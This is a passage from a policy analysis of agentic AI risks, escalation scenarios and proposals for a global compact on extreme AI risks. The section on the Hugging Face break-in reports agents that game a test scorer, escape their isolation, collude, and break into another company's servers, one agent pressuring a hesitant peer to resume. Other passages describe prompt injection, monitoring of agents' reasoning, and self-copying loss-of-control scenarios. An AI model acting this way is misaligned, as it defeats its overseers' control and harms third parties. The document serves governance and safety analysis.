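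The paper makes more cautious claims about weapons. It says that no documented weapon is known to combine all autonomous functions, and that no swarm is known to have chosen its targets collectively in combat. In January 2026 the Chinese army confirmed tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, but in a real swarm the drones would coordinate among themselves. They would need reliable communication despite jamming, a way to avoid hitting their own side, and enough computing power and energy on board each small aircraft.

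Their timetable is less convincing on biology. It places biological risks from agents more than three years away, yet in the text they warn that agents may in the near future recreate advanced biological design tools from public information. Both can be true if laboratory work remains the bottleneck, and they note that no one is known to have turned a language model's advice into a biological weapon. But a reader who looks only at the table would conclude that biosecurity can wait, which the text does not support.

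### Risks that agents amplify and risks they create

SIPRI reports that at the third REAIM summit, in February 2026, Vincent Boulanin discussed whether agentic AI poses fundamentally new challenges for peace and security. Rickli and Knappe argue that it worsens some existing risks and adds others that are specific to agents.

The older risks include invented facts, biased data, opaque reasoning, leaks of confidential material, and misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives that differ from what its operators want. Agents amplify these risks because they act on their errors and pass them on. If a chatbot invents a fuel depot, an officer may notice that it is not on the map, but an agent that makes the same error may send trucks there before anyone checks.

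Long plans make this worse. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly and cannot repair its mistakes, a 100-step plan succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Agents that check their work and try again do better, but only for mistakes they can detect and undo.

The risks specific to agents come from their permissions and their interactions with one another. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, or impersonate another agent. In one study cited in the paper, every multi-agent system tested could be compromised through the trust its agents placed in each other. Groups of agents may also behave in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal. The paper compares this to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars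 in market value temporarily disappeared.

The two categories partly overlap. Misalignment appears among the amplified risks, but deception, self-preservation and resistance to oversight, which are forms of misalignment, appear among the new ones. The division still helps a ministry that buys such systems. The ministry can extend the tests it already uses for other software to cover the amplified risks, but the agent-specific risks require new tests in which many agents work together and some are hostile.

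### Five routes to instability

The paper's sixth chapter describes how agents could destabilise international politics, beginning with adoption races. The American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI, and each announcement by one side puts pressure on the other to deploy agents before they are ready. Rickli and Knappe point out that haste can also produce a "first-mover disadvantage", because an army that adopts insecure agents first gives its enemies more to attack, while a "fast follower" can learn from the first army's mistakes. This argument could persuade a general staff because it appeals to military advantage and requires no sacrifice. But it holds only if other armies can see those mistakes, and armed forces usually hide them.

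Agents could also upset strategic stability by making attacks cheaper or faster than defences. The paper's main example is Operation Spider Web in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers. It cites damage of about seven billion dollars and a ratio of cost to damage between 1:50,000 and 1:100,000. By that ratio the operation cost only 70,000 to 140,000 dollars, which might pay for the drones but hardly for the planning and smuggling. The operation is also weak evidence about agents, because it did not depend on agents that made their own plans, although some of the drones reportedly had AI target recognition. The argument is stronger in cyberspace, where automated attacks may move faster than human defenders can respond.

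The third route is proliferation and misuse. A defence ministry will hesitate to use an agent that fails half the time, but a criminal or terrorist group can tolerate many failures. The paper refers to criminals with only basic coding skills who used agentic AI to write ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and then sold it online. Rickli and Knappe also discuss "rogue agents", which cause harm outside human control even though nobody misused them. Outdated permissions, poor monitoring or unexpected contact with other agents may be enough to cause this.

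The fourth route, escalation, has the most direct experimental support. Rickli and Knappe cite studies in which language models tended to escalate when making simulated foreign-policy decisions. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, some simulations ended with a model choosing a first strike or using nuclear weapons. The results are a reason not to let a model advise a government in a crisis without further testing. However, the models tested are several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues report no comparison with officials playing the same game, who might also have escalated. Rickli and Knappe recognise some of these limits and call for more realistic wargames.

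The last route, systemic effects, covers several different problems, including propaganda campaigns run by agents, opaque decisions about welfare payments and fewer jobs for young workers. Some of these could weaken a state over years, but they have little to do with a sudden crisis. The most relevant to security is that officials may gradually stop making decisions themselves, which resembles the "cognitive off-loading" that Gassal-Bosch and Cunningham fear.

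### An escalation path between two states

Rickli and Knappe name the elements of an escalation but do not follow one from beginning to end. In the following hypothetical case, two rival states use agents to defend their networks and assess intelligence.

1. Criminals break into a company that supplies State A's air force, using a rented server in State B. State A's defensive agent, whose goal is to keep the network secure, detects them.
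2. The agent traces the criminals to the server and enters it to find out what they took. Nobody ordered this, but the agent's permissions allow "active defence".
3. The same server holds maintenance data for State B's radars. State B's agent detects the intrusion, correctly attributes it to State A's air force and cuts the radars' data links as a precaution.
4. State A's intelligence agent notices that the radars have gone silent. In its records of past wars, such silence often came before an attack, so it recommends moving aircraft to other airfields. A general approves.
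5. State B's intelligence agent combines the intrusion with the movement of aircraft and reports that an attack is likely. The defence minister puts missile units on alert.
6. State A's agent treats the alert as confirmation of its earlier assessment.

This would be inadvertent escalation, since both governments meant only to defend themselves. Humans approved every movement of forces, and no agent malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The general and the minister went wrong because each saw the other side's reaction without knowing what had caused it. The first three steps might take only a few minutes, less time than an officer needs to brief a minister.

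The sequence is easiest to interrupt at the second step. A rule that defensive agents may never leave their own network would have prevented the rest, though the defenders would have learned less about the criminals. At the fourth step, the general would have doubted the assessment if he had known what his own side's defensive agent had just done. A shared record of all agents' actions, which analysts must consult before interpreting an enemy's behaviour, would therefore be more useful than another broad instruction to keep humans in control. At the fifth step, a telephone call between the two governments might still help.

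In Swissinfo's *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, Maxime Stauffer, head of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, proposes talks on such communication channels. He also says that states and other groups attack each other's networks almost routinely, and that attack and defence have so far been in balance, which is a reason to think most sequences of this kind would stop early. But he believes AI is disrupting that balance. Most governments have learned to regard a network intrusion as espionage rather than preparation for war, and an AI intelligence agent without that experience might treat it differently.

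### The break-in at Hugging Face

Eleven weeks after the GCSP published the paper, a group of agents carried out a real attack that nobody had ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they found ways round both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that was never intended for release.

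The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

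The agents had already worked out the answers by cheating. They inferred from a published description of the test that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. So they looked for information about the scorer, which they expected to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their results.

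Early reports made the agents' behaviour look more innocent. In late July Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. METR later found written reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it to help their "peers". According to OpenAI, one agent stopped because of such doubts, then resumed when another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits that their initial idea of what had happened was fundamentally wrong.

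METR's figures for messages and participants are more reliable than its account of motives. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they state that the report discloses any other removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and a model's written reasoning may not show everything that influences its actions.

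METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How the paper's forecasts fared

Rickli and Knappe wrote in April that agents had turned out to be "rather limited in their effectiveness". They cited an experiment with a company staffed entirely by agents, in which even the best ones completed only a quarter of their tasks. They also cited METR's finding that the length of programming tasks that models can complete had doubled about every seven months. That figure was already out of date, because METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

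The larger difficulty is that an average success rate is a poor guide to danger. If 700 agents independently try to find a way into a system, and each has only a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.9% (1 − 0.99^700). The agents in July were not independent. They shared their discoveries, so one success could help hundreds of others. An attack may need only one success, so its agents do not have to work nearly every time, as they would for an employer. The authors wrote that criminals can tolerate unreliable tools, but they did not apply this point to agents acting without a human attacker.

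Their timetable put fully autonomous cyber attacks one to three years away. The July attack arguably met that description within three months, because no human chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the break-in. However, OpenAI had given the agents offensive tasks and removed safeguards that its public products have, which could count against calling the attack fully autonomous. In a later test, OpenAI found that the ordinary instructions and software of its public product could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

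That result is more reassuring about the public product than about proliferation, since an attacker would leave such safeguards out. According to Defense One (2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are generally only a few months behind those of the big companies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI expects criminals to have a model as capable as the one in the July attack, without guardrails. If he is right, the third of the paper's five routes is more urgent than the paper suggests.

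Rickli and Knappe were more accurate about how things would go wrong. They warned that a group of agents might develop goals that differ from those of its members, that agents might trust one another too readily, and that safety work focused too much on single agents. SIPRI had raised similar concerns in an October 2025 essay and a later webinar, *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, which warned that agents interacting at scale may be hard to predict and control.

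The incident also makes the hypothetical escalation path more plausible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the main attack began. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. If the victim had been a defence ministry, it would have had several days in which to blame a foreign government, which might honestly have denied involvement.

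### Whether agents still pursue human goals

The July attack is a hard case for the claim that current agents are human-agency AI, but the claim still holds in the narrow sense. OpenAI's staff set the goal of solving the test, and the agents broke into another company because they expected this to help them pass. Similarly, an employee who bribes an official to win a contract is pursuing a goal the employer set. The employer did not choose the bribe, but it remains responsible for supervising its staff.

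Some of the behaviour fits the claim less well. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. These agents were no longer pursuing the goal a human had given them. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident, and reports that some stopped reasoning about their own assignment altogether, so their immediate goal came from another machine.

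The group's goal was still to pass OpenAI's test, and OpenAI had trained the models to seek success, so a defender of the claim could say that it holds. But this defence makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because people have trained every AI model and any goal can be traced back to them. Under such a definition, there would still be human agency after a complete loss of control, so it is of little use for judging whether anyone is in control now. The second half of the claim, that agents work in environments that people determine, was false in July because the agents had left theirs.

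It would be better to separate responsibility from control. The term "human-agency AI" is sensible for assigning responsibility, because it prevents a company or an army from blaming its software. States adopted the same principle for autonomous weapons when they agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing not only its assigned goal but also which means it will refuse, whose instructions it accepts and whether it stops when a task is impossible.

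Rickli's more recent remarks focus more on how agents pursue their goals. Before the neutrality vote of 27 September 2026, he told Swissinfo that an agent might now work out for itself how to reach the goal it was given, and even launch an attack with no human involved. He called this "something completely new" and considered the danger of mistakes or escalation more tangible. He still describes the agent as being given its goal, so he has not abandoned the claim about human agency. But the tone differs from that of the April paper, which emphasised hype and the long history of autonomous agents. The article does not mention the July attack, and he may have had other reasons for the change.

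### Conditions for using agents

Rickli and Knappe recommend that governments set conditions for buying agents, establish effective oversight and decide which tasks they may delegate. They say armed forces should attack their own agents in tests to find weaknesses, and policymakers should agree on definitions, standardise evaluations and report incidents. They accept that restrictions reduce the benefit of autonomy, and they expect little from a ban because of the rivalry between the great powers. They suggest the expert group on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits for discussing military agents, but acknowledge that states struggle to agree in such forums.

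After July, these recommendations can be more specific. Before buying an agent, a ministry could give it an impossible task and observe whether it reports the problem, keeps trying or looks for a way to cheat. The ministry could also have a second agent send it instructions that the second agent has no authority to give. It could withhold some test conditions from the supplier, since an agent that knows how it will be scored may behave well only for the test.

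Monitoring needs similar care. OpenAI concluded that its current system for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on those tests. The company now requires it for tests and training in which its most capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unnecessary pause in a laboratory wastes some time and money, but an army that applied the same rule to agents defending its network would also have to plan for an enemy who sets off false alarms to switch the defence off.

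## Extreme AI risks and the case for a global compact

The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained only a limited amount of private data, but some scientists and diplomats fear much larger, irreversible AI failures. The Strategic Foresight Group, the Mumbai think tank that ran the nuclear roundtables with the GCSP, launched a report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. The report called for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Thomas Greminger, the GCSP's director, spoke at the launch and argued for the compact again in August.

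### Misuse, accident, escalation and loss of control

Extreme AI risk is the possibility of very large, perhaps irreversible harm from AI through misuse, accident, escalation or loss of control. A power grid can illustrate all four. Misuse would include terrorists using an AI model to find weaknesses in the grid and black out a country. An accident could happen if the grid operator's own model misread its sensors and cut the power, but engineers could switch the model off. Escalation would begin if the government mistook the blackout for an enemy attack and retaliated. In a loss of control, the model would act outside human control, for example by copying itself to other computers, and the engineers could not readily stop it.

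These dangers need different remedies. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists reduces misuse, but it does nothing about a model that its well-meaning developers cannot stop. A hotline between governments may prevent retaliation for a blackout without making the grid safer. An agreement on "AI risk" can therefore address one danger thoroughly and leave out another.

In practice the dangers overlap, since a criminal might release an agent that then escapes the criminal's control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a classification that allows for this overlap and sorts risks by who acts: humans, AI, the two together, many agents or nobody. Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, makes a simpler distinction between intentional misuse and the unintended results of loss of control or misalignment.

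### Who produced the report

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) has 90 pages, about nine of which deal with the compact. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, wrote it with his team, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026). The ICT4Peace Foundation (2026), a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, says that AI experts from the Global North and South cooperated on it.

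The launch announcements name no funder. The most likely funder is the Future of Life Institute, which supported the nuclear roundtables. According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026), the two organisations have jointly steered a process since January 2025 to bring countries with substantial AI capabilities closer together on extreme risks. The report covers the same subject, but this does not establish that the institute paid for it. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes no such grant, though the page covers only some of that year's awards.

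The GCSP co-hosted the launch with the ICT4Peace Foundation and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. Greminger gave a keynote, and the GCSP researcher Christina Schori Liang anchored the event. The Centre's notice, *The essential convergence* (2026), carries the usual disclaimer, so the launch does not commit the Centre or the Swiss government to the compact.

An AI charter that the Normandy region discussed in April already ended with a call for a global compact on extreme risks, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Normandy Forum for Peace* (2026). But the group has been a partner of the Normandy Forum since 2019, and Waslekar taught at the event where students discussed the charter, so the charter is weak evidence of independent support.

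### Which risks the report counts as extreme

According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, the report identifies four categories of extreme AI risk. The first is offensive cyber capability, including the danger that AI in nuclear early warning leads to a miscalculation. The second is help with biological and chemical weapons. The report claims that non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. The third is large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The fourth is irreversible loss of human control over systems that might copy themselves, acquire resources, deceive their testers or improve themselves without supervision.

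This list mixes areas of harm with causes of harm. A cyber disaster could result from misuse, accident or escalation, and each would need different safeguards. Manipulation also fits poorly with the other three, because a country can recover from a propaganda campaign more easily than from an engineered pandemic.

The launch material is inconsistent about how many of these risks the compact should cover. GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the invitation to the event, lists only two "ultimate risks": AI that helps someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and AI that permanently escapes human control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article the Centre republished, uses the same term for all four categories. The narrower version is more realistic, because Washington and Beijing can probably agree that terrorists should not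 have a new pathogen but are unlikely to agree on what counts as propaganda.

Waslekar's team asks whether anyone can show that "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate", in a passage that Founding Fuel quotes. It does not try to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Epidemiologists use a similar test. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about five cases (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)), but at 1.1 it can keep growing. For a self-copying AI agent, the equivalent might be the number of further computers each copy takes over before someone removes it. The question is sensible because engineers can try to measure the answer, but the test is hard to pass because the answer depends on the defences of every network the agent might reach.

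The report also asks whether anyone should tolerate any risk to the survival of civilisation. It cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered before the first nuclear test in 1945 whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Taken literally, a standard of zero risk would stop nearly all work on advanced AI, because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. Compton himself accepted a small risk, and the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that his limit was about three in a million.

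The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI will end humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). His figure is a personal judgement rather than a calculation, but even if it were 30,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit that Compton applied to the bomb.

### What the compact asks of states

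The compact has five parts, which the report calls pillars:

| Pillar | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accord on extreme AI risks | Define unacceptable uses, including AI for weapons of mass destruction and systems capable of irreversible loss of control | Researchers have no agreed test for the second kind of system |
| Risk protocol | Set common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks | Standards may soon be out of date |
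| Incident reporting exchange | Share near misses, safety failures and newly found vulnerabilities | A company must first notice the incident |
| Insurance facility | Give insurers a reason to demand strict safety standards | No insurer could pay for the largest losses |
| Two-key launch system | Require both the developer and an independent body to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models | Harm may occur before release |

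At the launch, Waslekar suggested that states could define high-risk models by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to state, and regulators can check it before they know what a model can do. But if researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing, and stay below the threshold. The group accepts that states would have to review the figure, and wants to combine it with evidence of a model's abilities.

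The Forbes article recommends a deadline of about 72 hours for incident reports, similar to the one in New York's new law on frontier AI. A deadline helps only once the company understands what happened, and OpenAI took days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents. The exchange would also collect reports of near misses, which could reveal a problem earlier. foraus has also recommended watching for warning signals.

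Insurance works best for moderate losses. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, which a large AI company could pay as a premium, but the disaster itself would bankrupt the insurer. Governments would have to cover the rest, and if they did so too generously, developers would have less reason to be careful. Insurance is meaningless for human extinction because no one would survive to receive a payout.

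### The power of countries that buy AI

The report's most original proposal is "demand-side governance", under which countries that import AI set safety conditions for it. They could require risk assessments, certificates or insurance before a bank or hospital uses a model. The Strategic Foresight Group argues that rules for developers depend too much on a few states, and that many models reach other countries through downloads and cloud services. Brazil and South Africa have large markets, and the United Arab Emirates invests heavily in AI infrastructure. If such countries set the same conditions, a developer would have to meet them or lose a lot of business.

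This could reduce accidents in hospitals and power grids, because the people who run them must follow the rules. It would do less to prevent misuse, since a terrorist can download an open-weight model without a certificate. Loss of control may begin before a model reaches any market. For example, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage in July, and no importing country would have tested it. Buyers could base their purchases on how a company supervises its internal tests, but they would then need inspectors inside the company.

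### Greminger's argument for cooperation

Greminger set out his case most fully on 1 August 2026 in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an essay for the National University of Singapore and the South China Morning Post. On 27 August the GCSP published a shorter statement, *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), which repeats part of his launch speech almost word for word. Both carry a disclaimer that the views are his own.

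Greminger begins with self-preservation, since no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. A shared perception of threat may therefore be enough for even strategic rivals to cooperate and bring their responses closer together. He argues that a light arrangement could manage the danger, with states agreeing on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and collective ways of responding. To sceptics who consider the world too divided for new agreements, he replies that states have agreed within the past two years on a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation.

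In July he credited the report with the idea that the bar for cooperation is low, but in August he made the claim himself. He words it cautiously, with "may" and "can". The claim that a light framework can manage extreme risks is much more ambitious than the claim that frightened rivals may start talking, which is easy to accept. Successful talks would not show that such a framework can manage those risks.

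### How far the powers fear the same thing

The Forbes article makes the best case that perceptions of extreme AI risks are converging. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, and South Korean law and a Chinese standard both use a computing threshold near 10²⁶ operations. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to design a scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release.

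Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Emirati framework comes from a company, G42, and one of the Chinese frameworks comes from a Shanghai laboratory that worked with Concordia AI. The American scheme is voluntary, focuses on cybersecurity and rules out mandatory licences. The article says that Brazil has passed a law, but the report's summary describes the country as still developing one.

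Governments also have different priorities. At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in summer 2026, they were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Official concern has not grown steadily either. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the 2023 Bletchley Park summit as unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. The report itself concedes that perceptions of risk vary with a country's level of AI development.

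Some scientists have become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*. These warnings may influence governments, but they do not show what governments believe. Greminger's essay quotes Trump as saying of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

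The United States and China agree most about misuse. Bessent's protocol is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. The Korea Times described talks between American and Chinese economic officials shortly before the September summit as focused on financial stability and malign actors, and called for adding loss of control to the agenda. Greminger cites the two countries' shared interest in keeping models away from malign actors to support cooperation on extreme risks in general.

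### A game between two rivals

A simple hypothetical game shows why this difference matters. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from Greminger or the Strategic Foresight Group. Two states each choose to restrain their frontier AI development or to race. The table shows the value of each outcome to State A, and State B faces the same choice.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
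| **State A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State A races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3 to State A, because its leader believes that an AI nobody can control would also harm the winner. Let *p* be the probability that State B shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to State A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is worthwhile if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, so State B must be at least two-thirds likely to show restraint.

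If racing alone has a payoff of 5, because the winner can expect lasting dominance, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the value of *p*. Even a leader who is certain that State B will show restraint does better by racing, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4.

Greminger is right that perceptions matter, because a shared fear of losing control could reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. But shared fear may not be enough. Two leaders with the same fear will both race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to show restraint. And if one leader still values racing alone at 5, that state will race, so the other has no reason to hold back, however frightened its leader is.

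Verification could close part of this gap. If State A could detect a race early enough to catch up, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. If racing alone were still worth 3, the required probability would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Inspections can also raise *p*, because a state that expects discovery is less likely to cheat.

The two governments can cooperate more easily on keeping AI away from terrorists, because neither gains much by neglecting safeguards while the other maintains them. If the payoff from doing so were 1, each would cooperate once it thought the other was at least 40% likely to cooperate. Progress on preventing misuse is therefore weak evidence about whether the same governments would slow their own laboratories.

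The game leaves out competition between companies and the possibility of punishing a cheat in later rounds. Reducing the world to two states is less of a distortion, at least for computing power, because the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times.

### Shared fears and different responses

Greminger then reasons that similar perceptions lead to similar responses, but the historical record on this is mixed. Both superpowers feared nuclear war in the 1950s and responded by building more weapons. A government that considers advanced AI dangerous may likewise decide to build it before a less careful rival does. The two governments would then respond similarly, by racing, but this is not the convergence Greminger has in mind.

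The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperating, but verification limited how much they could agree on. The next year, they set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which each side could detect from its own territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the two rivals could not agree on inspections.

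Governments can accept the same scientific evidence and still disagree about whether to license models, rely on voluntary testing or leave companies alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but it makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes.

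### How much a light framework can do

Shared definitions would be useful, since nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark. Biological misuse can be defined fairly easily, for example as help with making a listed pathogen, but loss of control is harder to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, so a treaty that banned systems "capable of" loss of control would rely on a test that scientists are still developing.

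The minimum safeguards in the report are also more demanding than Greminger suggests. A two-key system would let an independent body stop a company from releasing a model, which is close to the licensing that Trump's order rejects. A government could accept incident reports and common definitions without accepting such a veto, but without the veto the compact would have no direct means of stopping a dangerous release.

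A collective response can limit the damage from an accident or a cyber attack. Governments could share the technical traces of a rogue agent, cut off its servers and help the victims. If the harm is irreversible, a response comes too late and only prevention helps. The compact could still be worthwhile, because a joint response may stop a small loss of control from becoming a large one. But Greminger's claim that a light framework could manage extreme risks is too strong for the worst cases.

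*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and Clare, 2024) proposed a more formal approach. A framework convention is a treaty in which states first accept general aims and procedures, then add more specific obligations, usually in protocols. It takes longer to negotiate than a light compact, but it would give states an agreed way to strengthen their commitments when the evidence of danger becomes clearer.

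### The treaties that Greminger cites

Greminger's two recent examples show that a divided UN can still produce treaties. The General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention in December 2024. States adopted the ocean treaty in June 2023, slightly earlier than he implies, although it entered into force in January 2026.

Neither treaty requires a great power to give up a possible decisive advantage. The cybercrime convention deals mainly with criminals, whom governments are usually glad to prosecute, and the ocean treaty lets states create protected areas on the high seas. The United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in 2025. The treaties are therefore better precedents for an agreement against the misuse of AI than for one in which states restrain their own laboratories.

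His essay adds older cases, including the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) also draw on experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü headed the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

The ozone treaty succeeded partly because companies could replace the harmful gases with other products. A state that gives up a powerful AI model may have no equally useful substitute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison because it deals with a technology that confers great power. Its use of inspectors supports the case for verification, and it has helped keep most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. But it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs, so its success is again better evidence that powerful states will cooperate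 to restrain others than that they will accept limits themselves.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

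This is good evidence for Greminger's more modest claim, since strategic rivals held talks on AI less than two months after his essay. An incident channel could also interrupt an unintended escalation between the two states' agents, even if both states continued to race.

The announced dialogue is weaker evidence that either state will restrain itself. The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, and before the summit The Standard had urged them to conclude a binding accord with strict containment of self-improving models and third-party safety audits. They announced only a dialogue. A government that intends to race gives up little by talking, and the talks may even help it learn what its rival is doing.

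A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the announcement should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer had thought real restraint 20% likely. Such a dialogue would be 80% likely if the two states were moving towards restraint, and 50% likely if they were not. The announcement then raises the chance of restraint only to about 29% (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)). A step that required a sacrifice would be more convincing, such as either government delaying a powerful model or letting foreign inspectors examine how a company trained it.

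### Loss of control in a national risk analysis

Members of a compact would also have to assess extreme risks at home. Switzerland's instrument for this is the Federal Office for Civil Protection's national risk analysis, which compares disasters and emergencies. In the 2020 edition, which covered 44 hazards, a long electricity shortage and an influenza pandemic were among the greatest risks. The office estimates how often natural disasters and technical failures will occur and how much damage they will do. For deliberate acts such as terrorism, it judges how plausible the event is.

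Misuse of AI fits the method for deliberate acts, and a failed data centre fits the method for technical failures. A large-scale loss of control over AI fits neither well, because nobody intends it and there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. The office could still describe a scenario, such as an agent that spreads through hospital networks and restores itself whenever staff delete it. Experts could then estimate the damage and identify which defences would help, without claiming to know the probability.

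Opinion surveys have to make similar distinctions. *Sicherheit*, an annual survey published by the Military Academy at ETH Zurich and the CSS, covers Swiss attitudes to security policy. A respondent who says AI is dangerous may be thinking of a fraudulent phone call in a cloned voice. Only separate questions about misuse and loss of control could show whether the public shares the fear that Greminger's argument depends on.

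## The proposal for a neutral AI research hub in Switzerland

Greminger hopes that a shared fear of catastrophe will make rivals cooperate on AI. Seven years earlier, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer of the CSS and the centre's director, Andreas Wenger, hoped that joint research would bring them together. Their paper in the series CSS Policy Perspectives proposed a politically neutral international laboratory for basic AI research, hosted by Switzerland (Fischer and Wenger, 2019). Diplomatic Courier reprinted a shorter version in June 2019, with a note that the views were the authors' own.

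### From a technology race to a shared laboratory

The argument for the hub starts from the dominance of a few large firms, mostly American and Chinese. They have the computing power, data and money that AI research needs, and they attract leading researchers with their salaries and working conditions. Public laboratories and smaller firms fall behind. Governments expect AI to redistribute economic and military power, so they treat it as a strategic resource. They fund research at home, screen foreign investments and consider limits on exports.

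Fischer and Wenger see two dangers in this. Countries without a strong AI industry may come to depend on foreign companies and the decisions of foreign governments. And if states believe that the first to adopt AI will gain an advantage, they may use immature systems in a "race to the bottom". The shorter version adds that machine-learning systems lack robustness and can cause accidents their designers did not foresee. Both texts are about accidents, inequality and dependence, and neither discusses an AI system that escapes human control.

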